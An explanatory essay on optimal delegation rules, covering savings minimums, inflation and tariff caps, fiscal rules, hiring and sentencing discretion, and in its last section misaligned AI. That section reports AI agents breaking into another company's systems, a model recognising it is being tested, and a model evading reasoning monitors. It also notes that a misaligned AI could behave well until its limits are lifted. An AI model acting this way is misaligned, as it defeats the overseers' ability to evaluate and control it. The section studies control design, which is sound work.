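Pension laws, central bank mandates, trade agreements and budget rules mostly rely on simple limits. Economists have applied delegation theory to each and found that, under certain conditions, the best rule is a single cap or floor.

| Policy | Principal | Agent | What the agent knows | Source of the bias | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
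| Saving | A person planning ahead | The same person when the time comes to spend | How much they need the money now | Temptation to spend | Minimum saving |
| Inflation | Society | Central bank | The state of the economy | The gain from unexpected inflation | Inflation cap |
| Tariffs | Two governments negotiating a treaty | The importing government, later on | Political pressure from its producers | Disregard for the harm abroad | Tariff cap |
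| Public debt | Society | The government in office | The value of extra spending now | Too much weight on the present | Deficit limit |

In their basic form, all four models assume that the principal knows how strong the bias is and is unsure only about the state.

### A minimum level of saving

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who will divide a sum between spending c and saving k. In advance, the person values this division at θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures the need to spend at the time of choosing. By then, temptation reduces the weight on saving, and the person maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1. A person with need θ therefore spends as much as they would have planned to spend with the greater need θ/β.

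Suppose θ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, U and W are logarithms, and β is 0.8. The planner wants to save a share 1/(1 + θ) of the money, but the tempted person saves only β/(θ + β). The best minimum, like the best cap in the running example, is what the planner would choose for the average θ among the cases where it binds. It binds when θ is above 1, and those values average 1.25, so the minimum is 1/2.25, or 44%. With weaker temptation, at β = 0.9, it is 42%. If β is 0.5 or less, the planner fixes saving at one half for every θ.

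If needs have an upper limit, the best rule includes a minimum level of savings that binds for some people. In the example, anyone with a need above 1.2 wants to spend more than the planner would approve even for the greatest possible need. The planner gains nothing by letting these people choose different amounts.

Amador and colleagues prove that a savings minimum alone is the best rule only if the density of needs does not fall too steeply in the range where people choose freely. When need rises by 1%, the density may fall by at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent, which is 6% for β = 0.8 and 3% for β = 0.5. If it falls faster, a narrow gap in the permitted spending levels can help, because more people will reduce their spending than increase it.

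The condition also excludes cases with only a few possible needs. With two possible needs, the planner can get the first best if temptation is weak enough. With three, the best rule may require the person to waste some money when they have the middle need, if that need is rare.

A person can impose the minimum saving with an account that pays the same return as any other but allows no withdrawals until later. The same model applies to minimum schooling, where the child knows how much they value leisure and the parent or government puts more weight on education than the child does.

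### A cap on inflation

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank that shares society's aims and knows more about the economy. The bias comes from timing, because once people have set wages and prices expecting some inflation rate, a little more inflation stimulates the economy. People foresee this temptation, so average inflation is higher and surprises nobody.

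A one-period simplification of this problem leads back to the running example. Let θ be the inflation rate that suits the economy, e the rate people expect and a the actual rate. Society's payoff is

−(a − θ)² + 2b(a − e).

The central bank takes e as given and chooses a = θ + b. But e equals the average of a, so the second term averages zero, and society's expected loss is the average of (a − θ)². If the suitable rate is uniform between 0% and 4% and the temptation adds one percentage point, the best cap on inflation is 3%. If the temptation adds two or more points, society should fix inflation at 2%.

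Athey and colleagues prove a result of this kind in a model with many periods. The best policy is a legal cap on inflation. The cap is tighter when the temptation to inflate is stronger, and it leaves no discretion when the temptation is strong enough.

### Tariffs below the cap

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agree on "bound" rates, which are caps rather than exact tariffs, and many apply lower tariffs. Amador and Bagwell (2013) explain both facts in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*. In their model, two governments sign a treaty to maximize their joint welfare before they know how much political pressure each will face from its own producers. Later, the importing government learns the pressure and chooses a tariff. It ignores the harm to the exporting country, so it usually wants a higher tariff than the two governments would choose together.

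In one of their examples, the weight γ that the government puts on its producers' profits measures pressure. A government free to choose sets a tariff of (8γ − 5)/[4(17 − 2γ)], while the joint ideal is 4(γ − 1)/(25 − 4γ). At γ = 1, where profits count the same as other people's gains, the two tariffs are 0.05 and 0. The difference shrinks as pressure rises, and at γ = 7/4 both tariffs equal 1/6, which is high enough to end all trade.

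If γ is uniform between 1 and 1.6, the best cap is 0.094. The cap binds when γ is above 1.3, and it equals the jointly ideal tariff for γ = 1.45, the average pressure in those cases. In the other half of cases, the government applies a tariff below the cap.

A tariff below the cap can still be higher than the joint ideal. At γ = 1, the government charges 0.05 when the joint ideal is zero. The gap between bound and applied rates also does not mean that the cap is too loose. Lowering the cap to 0.05 would close the gap, but it would also hold governments to 0.05 under heavy pressure, when the joint ideal is much higher.

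Amador and Bagwell prove that a cap is the best rule if the density of political pressure never falls as pressure rises and the importing government's welfare function is at most twice as curved as the joint one. A cap is still best if the treaty can also require wasteful procedures before a government may use a high tariff. They point out that a cap may not be best if there are only two levels of pressure. They also note that governments could do better by paying each other if the payments were sufficiently efficient, though trade disputes rarely end in payments.

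In the model, political pressure is a legitimate reason for a tariff, because the treaty maximizes the governments' welfare, which includes the extra weight on producers. If the principal instead gave everyone equal weight, γ would be part of the bias. The principal's ideal tariff in this example would then always be zero, so the principal would have no reason to leave any discretion.

### When the strength of the bias is unknown

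Amador and colleagues also consider a planner who does not know how strong the temptation will be, or how hard the person will find it to resist. The best rule still includes a minimum level of saving, and a modified condition on the distribution determines whether that minimum is enough by itself.

Suppose people cannot resist temptation at all, and the strength of temptation is unrelated to need. The modified condition then averages the expression in the original condition over the possible values of β. The original condition is strictest for the most tempted person. If it holds for that person over the full range of needs, it holds for everyone, and a simple minimum is the best rule whatever the mix of people. A uniform distribution of needs always meets this requirement.

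The form of the rule therefore survives doubt about the bias fairly well, but its level does not. The table continues the earlier example.

| What the planner knows about β | Minimum saving |
|---|---|
| It is 0.8 | 44.4% |
| It is 0.6 or 1, with equal chance | 46.1% |
| It is between 0.6 and 1 (max-min rule) | 48.3% |

The average β is also 0.8 in the second row, but uncertainty makes the limit tighter, as it did for caps, because the max-min planner sets the minimum for the most tempted person, whose β is 0.6.

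This doubt matters most for a pension system that imposes one minimum on everyone. People who correctly foresee their own temptation can choose how much to lock away, and they have no reason to misstate that temptation, because they are the principal when they make that choice. But people who underestimate their temptation will lock away too little.

Doubt about the central bank's temptation lowers the best inflation cap in the same way. Tariffs are different because the importing government ignores the harm abroad, so it chooses the same tariff whether that harm is large or small. If the size of the harm is uncertain but unrelated to political pressure, the negotiators can use its average, and more uncertainty around that average does not change the best cap. Doubt about a bias tightens a cap only when the agent's behaviour varies with the bias.

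### Limits that governments can break

The agent has had to obey the limit so far, but governments can borrow more than their own rules allow. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) reports that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and that governments complied with them only about half the time.

They study a government that puts too much weight on current spending and privately learns how valuable that spending is. With perfect enforcement, this is the same as the saving problem, and the best rule is a deficit limit. In their model, however, society can only threaten a penalty, which has a maximum size and hurts society as well as the government. For example, breaking the limit may raise the interest rate on the country's debt. In the European Union, this increase averages 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

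In the running example, a weak penalty changes the best cap. Suppose that breaking the cap lowers the agent's and the principal's payoffs by P each. The agent then obeys only if its favourite action is at most √P above the cap. Its highest possible favourite is 1 + b, so the lowest cap it will obey in every state is 1 + b − √P. With a bias of 1/4, the agent will obey the usual cap of 0.75 in every state only if P is at least 0.25.

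If the penalty is smaller, the principal should raise the cap until the agent always obeys it. Raising the cap slightly lets the agent take its favourite action in a few more states, with a loss of b² in each. It also prevents breaches in equally many states, where the loss would have been b² + P each time.

| Penalty P | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Loss if the cap stays at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
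| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| 0.04 | 1.05 | 0.055 | 0.067 |

Full discretion gives a loss of 0.0625, so with a penalty of 0.09 or 0.04, keeping the cap at 0.75 is worse than having no cap. The penalties add to the principal's loss, and the agent still does what it wants in the highest states. A cap set at the right level for the penalty helps even when the penalty is small.

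Halac and Yared find that the principal should sometimes accept breaches, when penalties are weak and the states that lead to breaches are rare. A breach in an emergency therefore does not prove that the limit was badly designed. Suppose that the state is above 0.8 only 2% of the time, and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 0.8. With a bias of 1/4 and a penalty of 0.09, a cap of 0.95 would prevent every breach but give a loss of 0.059. A cap of 0.75 gives a smaller loss of 0.048, even though the agent breaks it whenever the state is above 0.8.

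Such a rule resembles a limit with a costly escape clause. Amador and Bagwell find that, under their conditions, an escape clause for exceptional political pressure does not improve on the best tariff cap. But they assume that governments obey the treaty, while the case for an escape clause here depends on weak enforcement.

The best penalty in Halac and Yared's model is either zero or the maximum. Graduated penalties would make the government borrow less at the margin, but they would also harm society more often. If penalties hurt only the government, and a wide enough range of them were available, graduated penalties could achieve the first best.

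They also find that stronger penalties should come with a tighter limit. For example, a country that creates an independent fiscal council to improve enforcement should also lower its permitted deficit. If society already expects the government to break the limit sometimes, it should loosen the limit when it expects greater spending needs, because breaches would otherwise become frequent and punishing them would do too much harm.

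Weak enforcement can also reverse the ally principle. In the running example with a uniform state, the best cap is the larger of 1 − b and 1 + b − √P. If P is 0.25, an agent with a bias of 1/4 gets a cap of 0.75, while one with a bias of 1/2 gets a cap of 1, because it would break any lower cap in the highest states. A max-min principal that raises the largest bias it considers possible from 1/4 to 1/2 should therefore raise its cap from 0.75 to 1. With perfect enforcement, it would lower the cap to 0.5.

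Sometimes no outside body can penalize a government for breaking a fiscal rule. Chile's government broke its rule in 2009, and the next administration continued to ignore it. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) studies rules that governments obey only when it is in their own interest. The best rule is still a deficit limit. A breach is punished with a limit on surpluses, which encourages overspending, and fiscal discipline returns once a government has respected the surplus limit.

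### Floors for benefit screeners

Many governments rely on local officials to decide who gets a benefit. These officials may know no more than the policymaker about an applicant's needs, but they can see how much work or paperwork the applicant completes. *Delegated Costly Screening* (Malladi, 2021) studies how a policymaker should limit the benefits that these officials, called screeners, may offer.

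The screener offers a menu in which applicants can get a larger benefit by doing more work. Both the screener and the policymaker want to avoid giving applicants the wrong benefit and to spare them unnecessary work. They judge a menu by its worst result across applicant types, but may disagree about the relative importance of the two aims.

In an example with two types of applicant, the first should ideally get no benefit and the second should get one unit. The first type would do at most one unit of work for each extra unit of benefit, and the second would do more. To separate them, the screener offers a small benefit without requiring work and a larger one that requires just enough work to deter the first type. Increasing the small benefit gives the first type too much but reduces the work the second must do.

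Suppose the loss from a wrong benefit is the squared error, and the loss from work is the amount of work. The menus below are best for different weights on errors, with the remaining weight on work.

| Weight on errors | Free benefit | Larger benefit | Work required for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Suppose the policymaker's weight on errors is 0.8 and the screener's is 0.9. Malladi's rule sets a floor at the lowest benefit in the policymaker's own best menu, which is 0.375. This floor forces the screener to raise the free benefit. The screener's worst case is then the first type of applicant, who receives 0.375 for nothing, and no change to the rest of the menu can improve it. The policymaker's own menu is therefore among the screener's best choices. If the screener picks it, the policymaker's worst-case loss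 falls from 0.136 to 0.1125.

Malladi proves that such a floor is sufficient whenever the screener cares more about errors than the policymaker does, so the policymaker needs to know only the direction of the bias, not its size. But the result assumes that the screener settles ties in the policymaker's favour. In the example, a screener that settled the tie in its own favour would keep the larger benefit at 0.94, and the policymaker's loss would be 0.116. The floor would still help, but slightly less.

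If the screener cares more about sparing applicants work, the floor has no effect. For example, a screener with a weight of 0.7 already offers a free benefit of 0.44. A cap does not help either, and any rule that does improve on full discretion must forbid some intermediate benefits. Such a rule is meant to make the screener choose a lower free benefit, but a screener with a slightly different bias may choose a higher one instead. Malladi proves that every such rule makes the policymaker worse off with some screener biased in the same direction.

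The floor is also a max-min rule for a policymaker who does not know the direction of the bias. The worst case is a screener that cares only about sparing applicants work, and no restriction can improve the policymaker's guarantee against that screener. The floor leaves that screener's choice unchanged and helps with screeners biased the other way. Malladi extends part of this result to any disagreement about errors and work. Under the worst-case criterion, the floor never makes the policymaker worse off than full discretion. The same holds for average losses if the loss from errors rises at an increasing rate and the loss from work is proportional to the amount of work.

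These results depend on the screener learning about applicants from the work they choose to do. If the screener orders tests instead, a floor can leave the policymaker worse off than having no floor. In Malladi's example, 99% of applicants belong to one of two types, and without a floor the screener uses a test that tells those two apart and lowers the policymaker's payoff by 1. With a floor, both types receive the same benefit, so there is no reason to distinguish them. The screener switches to a test that separates the rarer types and lowers the policymaker's payoff by 2.

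## Limits on hiring managers and judges

A company with hundreds of recruiters, or a court system with hundreds of judges, usually applies one rule to all of them, although their biases differ and nobody observes those biases directly. When many recruiters or judges decide similar cases, researchers can compare their decisions and estimate how much discretion worsens outcomes.

### Managers who overrule a test

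*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers for a single repetitive task, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires. About 91,000 of these came after testing began, when 445 managers chose from 400,000 applicants.

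The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. Turnover was costly for these firms, since the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, so the ratings were useful and at least some managers used them.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the count by the largest number possible in that pool, because some pools allow more exceptions than others. The average rate was 22%.

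A manager may make many exceptions because interviews reveal a lot about applicants, or because the manager favours the wrong people. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, whereas they would have made better ones if informative interviews were the only reason for exceptions. Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. It lengthened tenures by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

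Some passed-over applicants were hired from the same pool in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. Managers did not seem to be giving up longer tenure to get faster workers. Among 62,427 workers whose hourly output the firms recorded, those hired by managers with high exception rates were no more productive.

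The study is observational and compares managers who chose to make different numbers of exceptions. The data do not record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down an offer looks the same as one who ignored them. The results hold in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this confusion is less likely. But no firm forced its managers to follow the test, so the study cannot show how well strict obedience would have worked.

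It also cannot separate bias from poor judgement. A manager who favours applicants who share their hobbies and one who is overconfident about reading people in interviews will both make exceptions that turn out badly. Armstrong's theorem covers mistaken agents as well as biased ones, so a firm deciding only how much discretion to allow does not need to tell them apart. The difference matters for other remedies, because feedback about past hires may correct a mistaken belief but will not change a preference.

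### A floor on the average test score

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a firm might limit the number of exceptions. But a simple count treats an applicant who narrowly missed the cutoff the same as one who scored far below it. Frankel (2021) works out a better limit in *Selecting Applicants*.

In the model, a firm must hire a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. The firm and its hiring manager both see each applicant's test score, but only the manager sees a further signal, such as an impression from an interview. The manager also has a bias for or against each applicant. The firm wants the highest average quality among its hires, while the manager wants the highest average of quality plus bias.

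Suppose first that the firm knows how well informed and how biased the manager is. Under fairly general conditions, the firm does best by setting a quota for each test score, as a share of the applicants with that score, and letting the manager choose which of them to accept. It sets the quotas so that the last applicant accepted has the same expected quality at every score. Otherwise it could gain by moving a place from one score to another.

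If quality, test errors, the manager's signals and the biases are all normally distributed, and the biases are unrelated to everything else, the firm can replace the whole schedule of shares with one number, a minimum average test score for the people hired. A manager who wants to hire someone with a low score must make up for it by hiring others with higher scores, so a large exception limits the manager's other choices more than a small one.

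The supplement to Frankel's article gives an example in which the firm hires a third of the applicants. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manager's bias and the error in the manager's signal also have a standard deviation of 1, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2. Hiring strictly by the test gives an average quality of 0.488, and giving the manager full discretion yields 0.486. The best floor on the average test score yields 0.591.

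The rule also works with small pools if the floor adjusts to the actual applicants' scores. When the manager fills 4 places from 12 applicants, the floor achieves 72% of the possible improvement over hiring strictly by the test. With 32 places and 96 applicants, it achieves 96%.

Suppose the firm knows how well informed its managers are but not how biased they are. A more biased manager wants to hire people with lower scores, while the firm wants that manager to follow the test more closely. Letting managers choose their own average score would therefore give the most freedom to the most biased managers, whom the firm most wants to restrict. Frankel proves that the best rule sets the same required average for every manager.

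The table applies this result to the same example, except that half of the managers have no bias and the other half have biases with a standard deviation of 2. It shows the average quality of the people hired.

| Rule | Unbiased manager | Biased manager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire strictly by the test | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Full discretion | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.548 |
| Average score of at least 1.85 (Bayesian) | 0.794 | 0.491 | 0.642 |
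| Average score of at least 2.28 (max-min) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.605 |
| Best rule for each manager, if known | 0.813 | 0.522 | 0.668 |

The Bayesian floor hurts the firm only slightly if the manager is unbiased, and it prevents most of the harm from a biased one. The max-min floor is the one suited to a biased manager. If biases could be arbitrarily large, a firm using the max-min criterion would hire based only on the test.

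In this example, an unbiased manager with full discretion also overrules the test often. That manager's hires have an average score of 1.46, compared with 2.44 when hiring strictly follows the test. Exceptions alone are therefore weak evidence of bias, so Hoffman and colleagues had to look at how the hires turned out.

The firm may also be unsure how much its managers learn from interviews. A manager who learns little should follow the test closely, and will want to if he is not too biased. Under further conditions on the distribution of managers, the best rule is then a floor that some managers choose to exceed. Those at the floor are a mix of well-informed managers and biased ones.

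To calculate the best floor, the firm needs to know how the managers' information and biases are distributed. Frankel suggests that it could instead try different floors and compare the performance of the people hired under each. Pooling results across many managers is safer than basing each manager's floor on their own record, since managers who expected their record to affect their floor might change whom they hire.

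A firm that can hide the test scores from its managers can do better still. It asks a manager to report their private signal for every applicant, then checks the variance of the reports and their covariance with the hidden scores. The firm knows what both should be if the reports are honest, and a manager who distorts the reports cannot match both. If either doesn't match, the firm hires at random, which the manager likes less than honest selection. Frankel shows that this gives the firm its first-best outcome when it knows the manager's type. The check depends only on how well informed the manager is, so the firm would not need to know the manager's bias.

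### Judges before and after Booker

Until the late 1980s, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence within wide legal limits. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites research from 1974 in which one judge would have given a defendant three years and another twenty. Congress responded to this disagreement by narrowing the limits, in line with Armstrong's theorem. In 1984 it created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which gave judges a range for each case.

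In United States v. Booker (2005), the Supreme Court found that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Decisions in 2007 then weakened the appeal courts' review of sentences and allowed judges to depart from a guideline because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

To measure the effect, Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. Most courts assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should receive similar cases, and persistent differences in their sentences should come from the judges. Yang dropped the courthouses where assignment did not look random, which left 270,334 cases. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before Booker and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions.

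Yang also cites estimates from the years when the guidelines began, which give the expected difference between two judges. If judges' effects are normally distributed, as Yang assumes, that difference is 1.13 times their standard deviation, so all the figures can be converted and put in one table.

| Period | Guidelines | Expected difference between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1987 | None in force for most of the period | 4.9 months |
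| 1988–1993 | Mandatory | 3.9 months |
| 2000 to Booker | Mandatory | 2.9 months |
| December 2007 to September 2009 | Advisory | 6.0 months |

The earlier and later figures come from different courts and methods, so only the changes within each pair are reliable. Differences between judges fell when the limits became binding and rose when they became advisory.

Booker's contribution to the later rise is less certain. The ruling applied to every judge at once, so there was no comparison group. Congress had also tightened the rules in 2003, and departures from the guidelines were unusually rare just before the ruling. In the published version of the article, Yang (2014) finds that judges appointed after Booker seem less anchored to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system, so part of the change may have come from new judges.

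In *Booker Rules*, Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) dispute the case for restoring tighter limits. They point to disparities under the mandatory guidelines and argue that giving judges more discretion improved racial fairness. But Cohen and Yang found that, relative to similar non-Black defendants, Black defendants received 3.0 months more from judges appointed by Republican presidents than from judges appointed by Democratic presidents, and that such differences grew when judges had more discretion.

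The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares judges in the same city by how far their sentences depart, on average, from the guideline minimum. The Commission found that differences grew more slowly after 2011 but generally persisted. Law360 reported an exception in Oklahoma City, where differences between judges had shrunk since Booker. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, a retrospective twenty years after the ruling, still describes more unwarranted disparity both between and within districts.

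All these studies measure a drawback of discretion but not its benefit: a judge can respond to facts the guidelines do not cover. Suppose the harm from a wrong sentence rises with the square of the error, and judges are right on average. The increase in Yang's standard deviation from 2.6 to 5.3 months then does as much harm as adding an unrelated error of about 4.6 months to every case. If the mandatory guidelines had been causing larger errors than that, and judges used their new freedom to correct them, sentencing improved even though sentences varied more from judge to judge.

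Nobody observes the right sentence in each case, so the sentencing data cannot settle this. For hiring, Hoffman and colleagues could at least see how long each worker stayed. In a 2010 survey of judges that Yang cites, 75% preferred the advisory system and 3% the mandatory one, but agents tend to like discretion whether or not it serves the principal.

### Discretion that moves to prosecutors

The guideline range and any mandatory minimum depend on the charge, which the prosecutor chooses. A mandatory minimum is the lowest sentence the law sets for certain offences, and Booker did not remove these minimums.

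Yang's published article finds that prosecutors do not charge such offences in every eligible case. They appear to consider who the judge is, possibly by adding charges after the court has assigned the case. A prosecutor who does this has an advantage over Armstrong's principal, who must set one limit for agents it cannot tell apart. But prosecutors will choose the floor to suit their own aims, which may differ from the legislature's.

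Rehavi and Starr, in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of this difference, especially charges that carried a mandatory minimum.

Many studies of judges would miss that difference. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) points out that researchers usually compare defendants who have the same recommended sentence. That recommendation already reflects the charge, the plea bargain and the court's findings of fact, so the estimate leaves out any disparity from those stages.

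The running example shows how misleading it can be to evaluate a rule by the disparity between judges. Suppose the action is the sentence, judges have a bias of 0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, and prosecutors have a bias of 0.25. If judges decide freely, the expected loss is 0.01. If a strict rule ties the sentence to the charge and prosecutors can choose any charge, prosecutors get the sentence they want and the loss is 0.0625. All judges then give the same sentence in the same case, so a study based on random assignment would find no disparity between them, even though the loss is about six times as large.

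Adding the best cap on charges would reduce the loss only to 0.042. In this example, the legislature does better by leaving the decision to the judges, because they are less biased than the prosecutors. The opposite could be true if the biases were reversed, so the legislature needs to know something about both groups before it limits either.

Frankel's floor on test scores has a similar weakness if managers can influence the scores. A manager who coaches favoured applicants for the test can hire them and still meet the required average.

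## Delegating to an AI system that may be misaligned

Courts give similar cases to many judges, so researchers can measure how far one judge differs from another. Developers of AI systems have a harder problem, since a model may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

A misaligned AI system that knows when it is being tested might get the same perfect score as an aligned one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates this problem. After some of its agents broke into another company's systems that summer, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra's written reasoning mentions much more often that it may be under evaluation. According to Transformer,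 a publication that covers AI, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its own tests of Astra less useful. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to try.

### Limiting what the agent knows

A school cannot stop a teacher from reading the essays, so the rules described so far mostly limit what the agent may do. The designer of an AI system also chooses what data the system gets.

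In the running example, withholding data from the agent can halve the loss. Suppose the bias is fixed but could be anything between −1/4 and 1/4. If the agent sees the exact state, the lowest loss the principal can guarantee is 0.042, by allowing actions between 0.25 and 0.75. But suppose the principal, who cannot interpret the data, withholds enough of them that the agent can tell only whether the state is above or below 1/2, and allows just two actions, 1/4 and 3/4. In the lower half the state averages 1/4, so the agent's favourite action is at most 1/2 and it picks 1/4. By the same reasoning, it picks 3/4 in the upper half. The loss is then 1/48, or 0.021.

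This rule has a gap, so it carries the usual risks of gaps. If the bias is really 0.26, the agent always chooses 3/4 and the loss is 0.146.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies limiting the information given to an AI that decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 to the designer if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help (the group's base rate) but cannot identify those patients. The AI can identify them as far as its inputs allow. It either maximizes or minimizes the designer's payoff, and the designer does not know which.

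The designer can set a quota that fixes the share of each group the AI treats, much like the hiring quotas in the previous section. The designer can also choose inputs that limit how much the AI can learn about any patient. With a lower bound of 1/3, for example, the AI cannot identify any patients whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3. An upper bound limits how sure the AI can be that a treatment will work.

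Fudenberg and Liang's designer weighs the best case against the worst, as Hurwicz proposed. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its inputs are as useful as the bounds allow. In the worst case, it is misaligned and its inputs are as useful as possible for doing harm.

In the paper's main example, the base rate is 4/9 and the weight on the worst case is 5/8. Suppose the AI has unrestricted inputs and must treat 4/9 of the group. At best, it treats exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. At worst, it treats only patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. The weighted payoff is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

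Now suppose the designer sets a lower bound of 1/3 and a quota of 1/6. At best, the inputs identify a sixth of the group who are certain to benefit, while everyone else has a 1/3 chance of benefiting. An aligned AI treats that sixth, for a payoff of 1/6. A misaligned AI fills the quota with patients whose chance is 1/3, so a third of them still benefit and the payoff is only −1/18. The weighted payoff is +1/36.

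In the best case, these inputs work like a medical test that never gives a false positive but misses five in eight of the patients who would benefit. A designer who knew what a positive result meant could use such a test without any AI. The method is useful for data such as scans or clinical notes, when the designer knows how informative they could be but not how to interpret them.

### Why a quota is not enough

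With unrestricted inputs and a base rate of 4/9, any quota r up to 4/9 gives a payoff of r at best and −r at worst. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with quotas alone, raising the best-case payoff always lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore ignore the AI, and one who puts less than half on it should rely on the AI fully. The quota still limits the damage, because without one a misaligned AI could treat the entire 5/9 of people whom the treatment would not help.

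Restricting the inputs improves the trade. Let p be the base rate, below 1/2, and t the lower bound. The inputs can mark at most a share

r = (p − t)/(1 − t)

of the group as certain to benefit, and the designer sets the quota at that share. An aligned AI then gains r and a misaligned one loses r(1 − 2t), so the designer stands to gain 1/(1 − 2t) for each unit at risk. That ratio is 1 without a lower bound and 3 with a bound of 1/3. But a higher bound also reduces r, and with it the possible gain. If η is the weight on the worst case, the weighted payoff is

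(p − t)/(1 − t) − 2η(p − t),

which is highest at t = 1 − √[(1 − p)/(2η)], or at zero if that expression is negative. The table applies the formula to a base rate of 4/9.

| Weight on the worst case | Lower bound | Quota and best-case payoff | Worst-case payoff | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.444 | −0.444 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.255 | −0.125 | 0.065 |
| 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.028 |
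| 0.8 | 0.411 | 0.057 | −0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 or more | No reliance on the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer restricts information in only one direction and leaves the upper bound at 1. If the AI could not tell from its inputs which patients were certain to benefit, it would have to treat more people to do the same good, which would also give a misaligned AI more chances to do harm.

When the base rate is above 1/2, the designer would treat everyone by default, so the AI's job is to find patients not to treat. The designer should then let the inputs show clearly that a treatment would fail, but limit how clearly they can show that it would work.

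### Where to rely on the AI first

Fudenberg and Liang's third result is that a cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups whose base rate is closest to 1/2, the point at which treating and not treating are equally good.

The patients' chances must average out to the base rate, so the lower bound cannot exceed it. The ratio of gain to risk is therefore always below 1/(1 − 2p), where p is the base rate. For a base rate of 4/9, this limit is 9 to 1. For a base rate of 1/10, it is only 1.25 to 1, because a misaligned AI can always find patients whom the treatment is very unlikely to help. The next table covers the three age groups in the paper's second example. The last column gives the improvement over the best decision without the AI.

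| Age | Base rate | Weight on the worst case at which reliance ends | Improvement at a weight of 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 | None |

The threshold is 1/2 only because success and failure count equally. If a failed treatment did three times as much harm as a successful one did good, the threshold would be 3/4, and reliance in the youngest group would end at a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.90.

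### Neither friend nor foe

An AI that is neither wholly friendly nor wholly hostile gives a payoff between the two extremes, so the worst-case figure is still guaranteed. For example, an AI that picks patients by their ability to pay, when that is unrelated to who benefits, causes an average loss of 1/54 under the quota of 1/6.

But planning for a hostile AI can lead to much worse results if the real problem is milder. Suppose the AI wants to help patients but also likes treating people regardless of who they are. This is the kind of constant bias that Frankel's budget addresses. The quota fixes the number of treatments, so the AI does best by choosing the right patients, and with fully informative inputs it achieves 4/9. Restricting its inputs would reduce that to at most 1/6 without adding any protection. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems to future work, and a designer who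 suspects this kind of bias should use the quota instead of restricting inputs.

They also assume that the inputs are useful exactly when the AI is aligned. In practice, an aligned AI might get useless inputs. Because the quota is exact, the AI would still have to treat a sixth of the group, more or less at random, and would lose 1/54. Requiring the AI to treat at most a sixth would avoid this loss without changing the best or worst case.

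The bounds may be hard to establish. Fudenberg and Liang point out that AI systems can find patterns their designers cannot verify, and such a system may learn more from clinical notes than the designer thought possible. If the true lower bound in the main example were 0.3 instead of 1/3, the worst case would fall only from −0.056 to −0.067. If the inputs were unrestricted, it would be −0.167, and the designer would have done better to treat nobody.

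### Trust that grows with good results

The designer in this model sets the AI's limits once, though it might be more natural to start with tight limits and lift them if the AI does well. A misaligned AI could exploit that plan by behaving well until the limits are gone.

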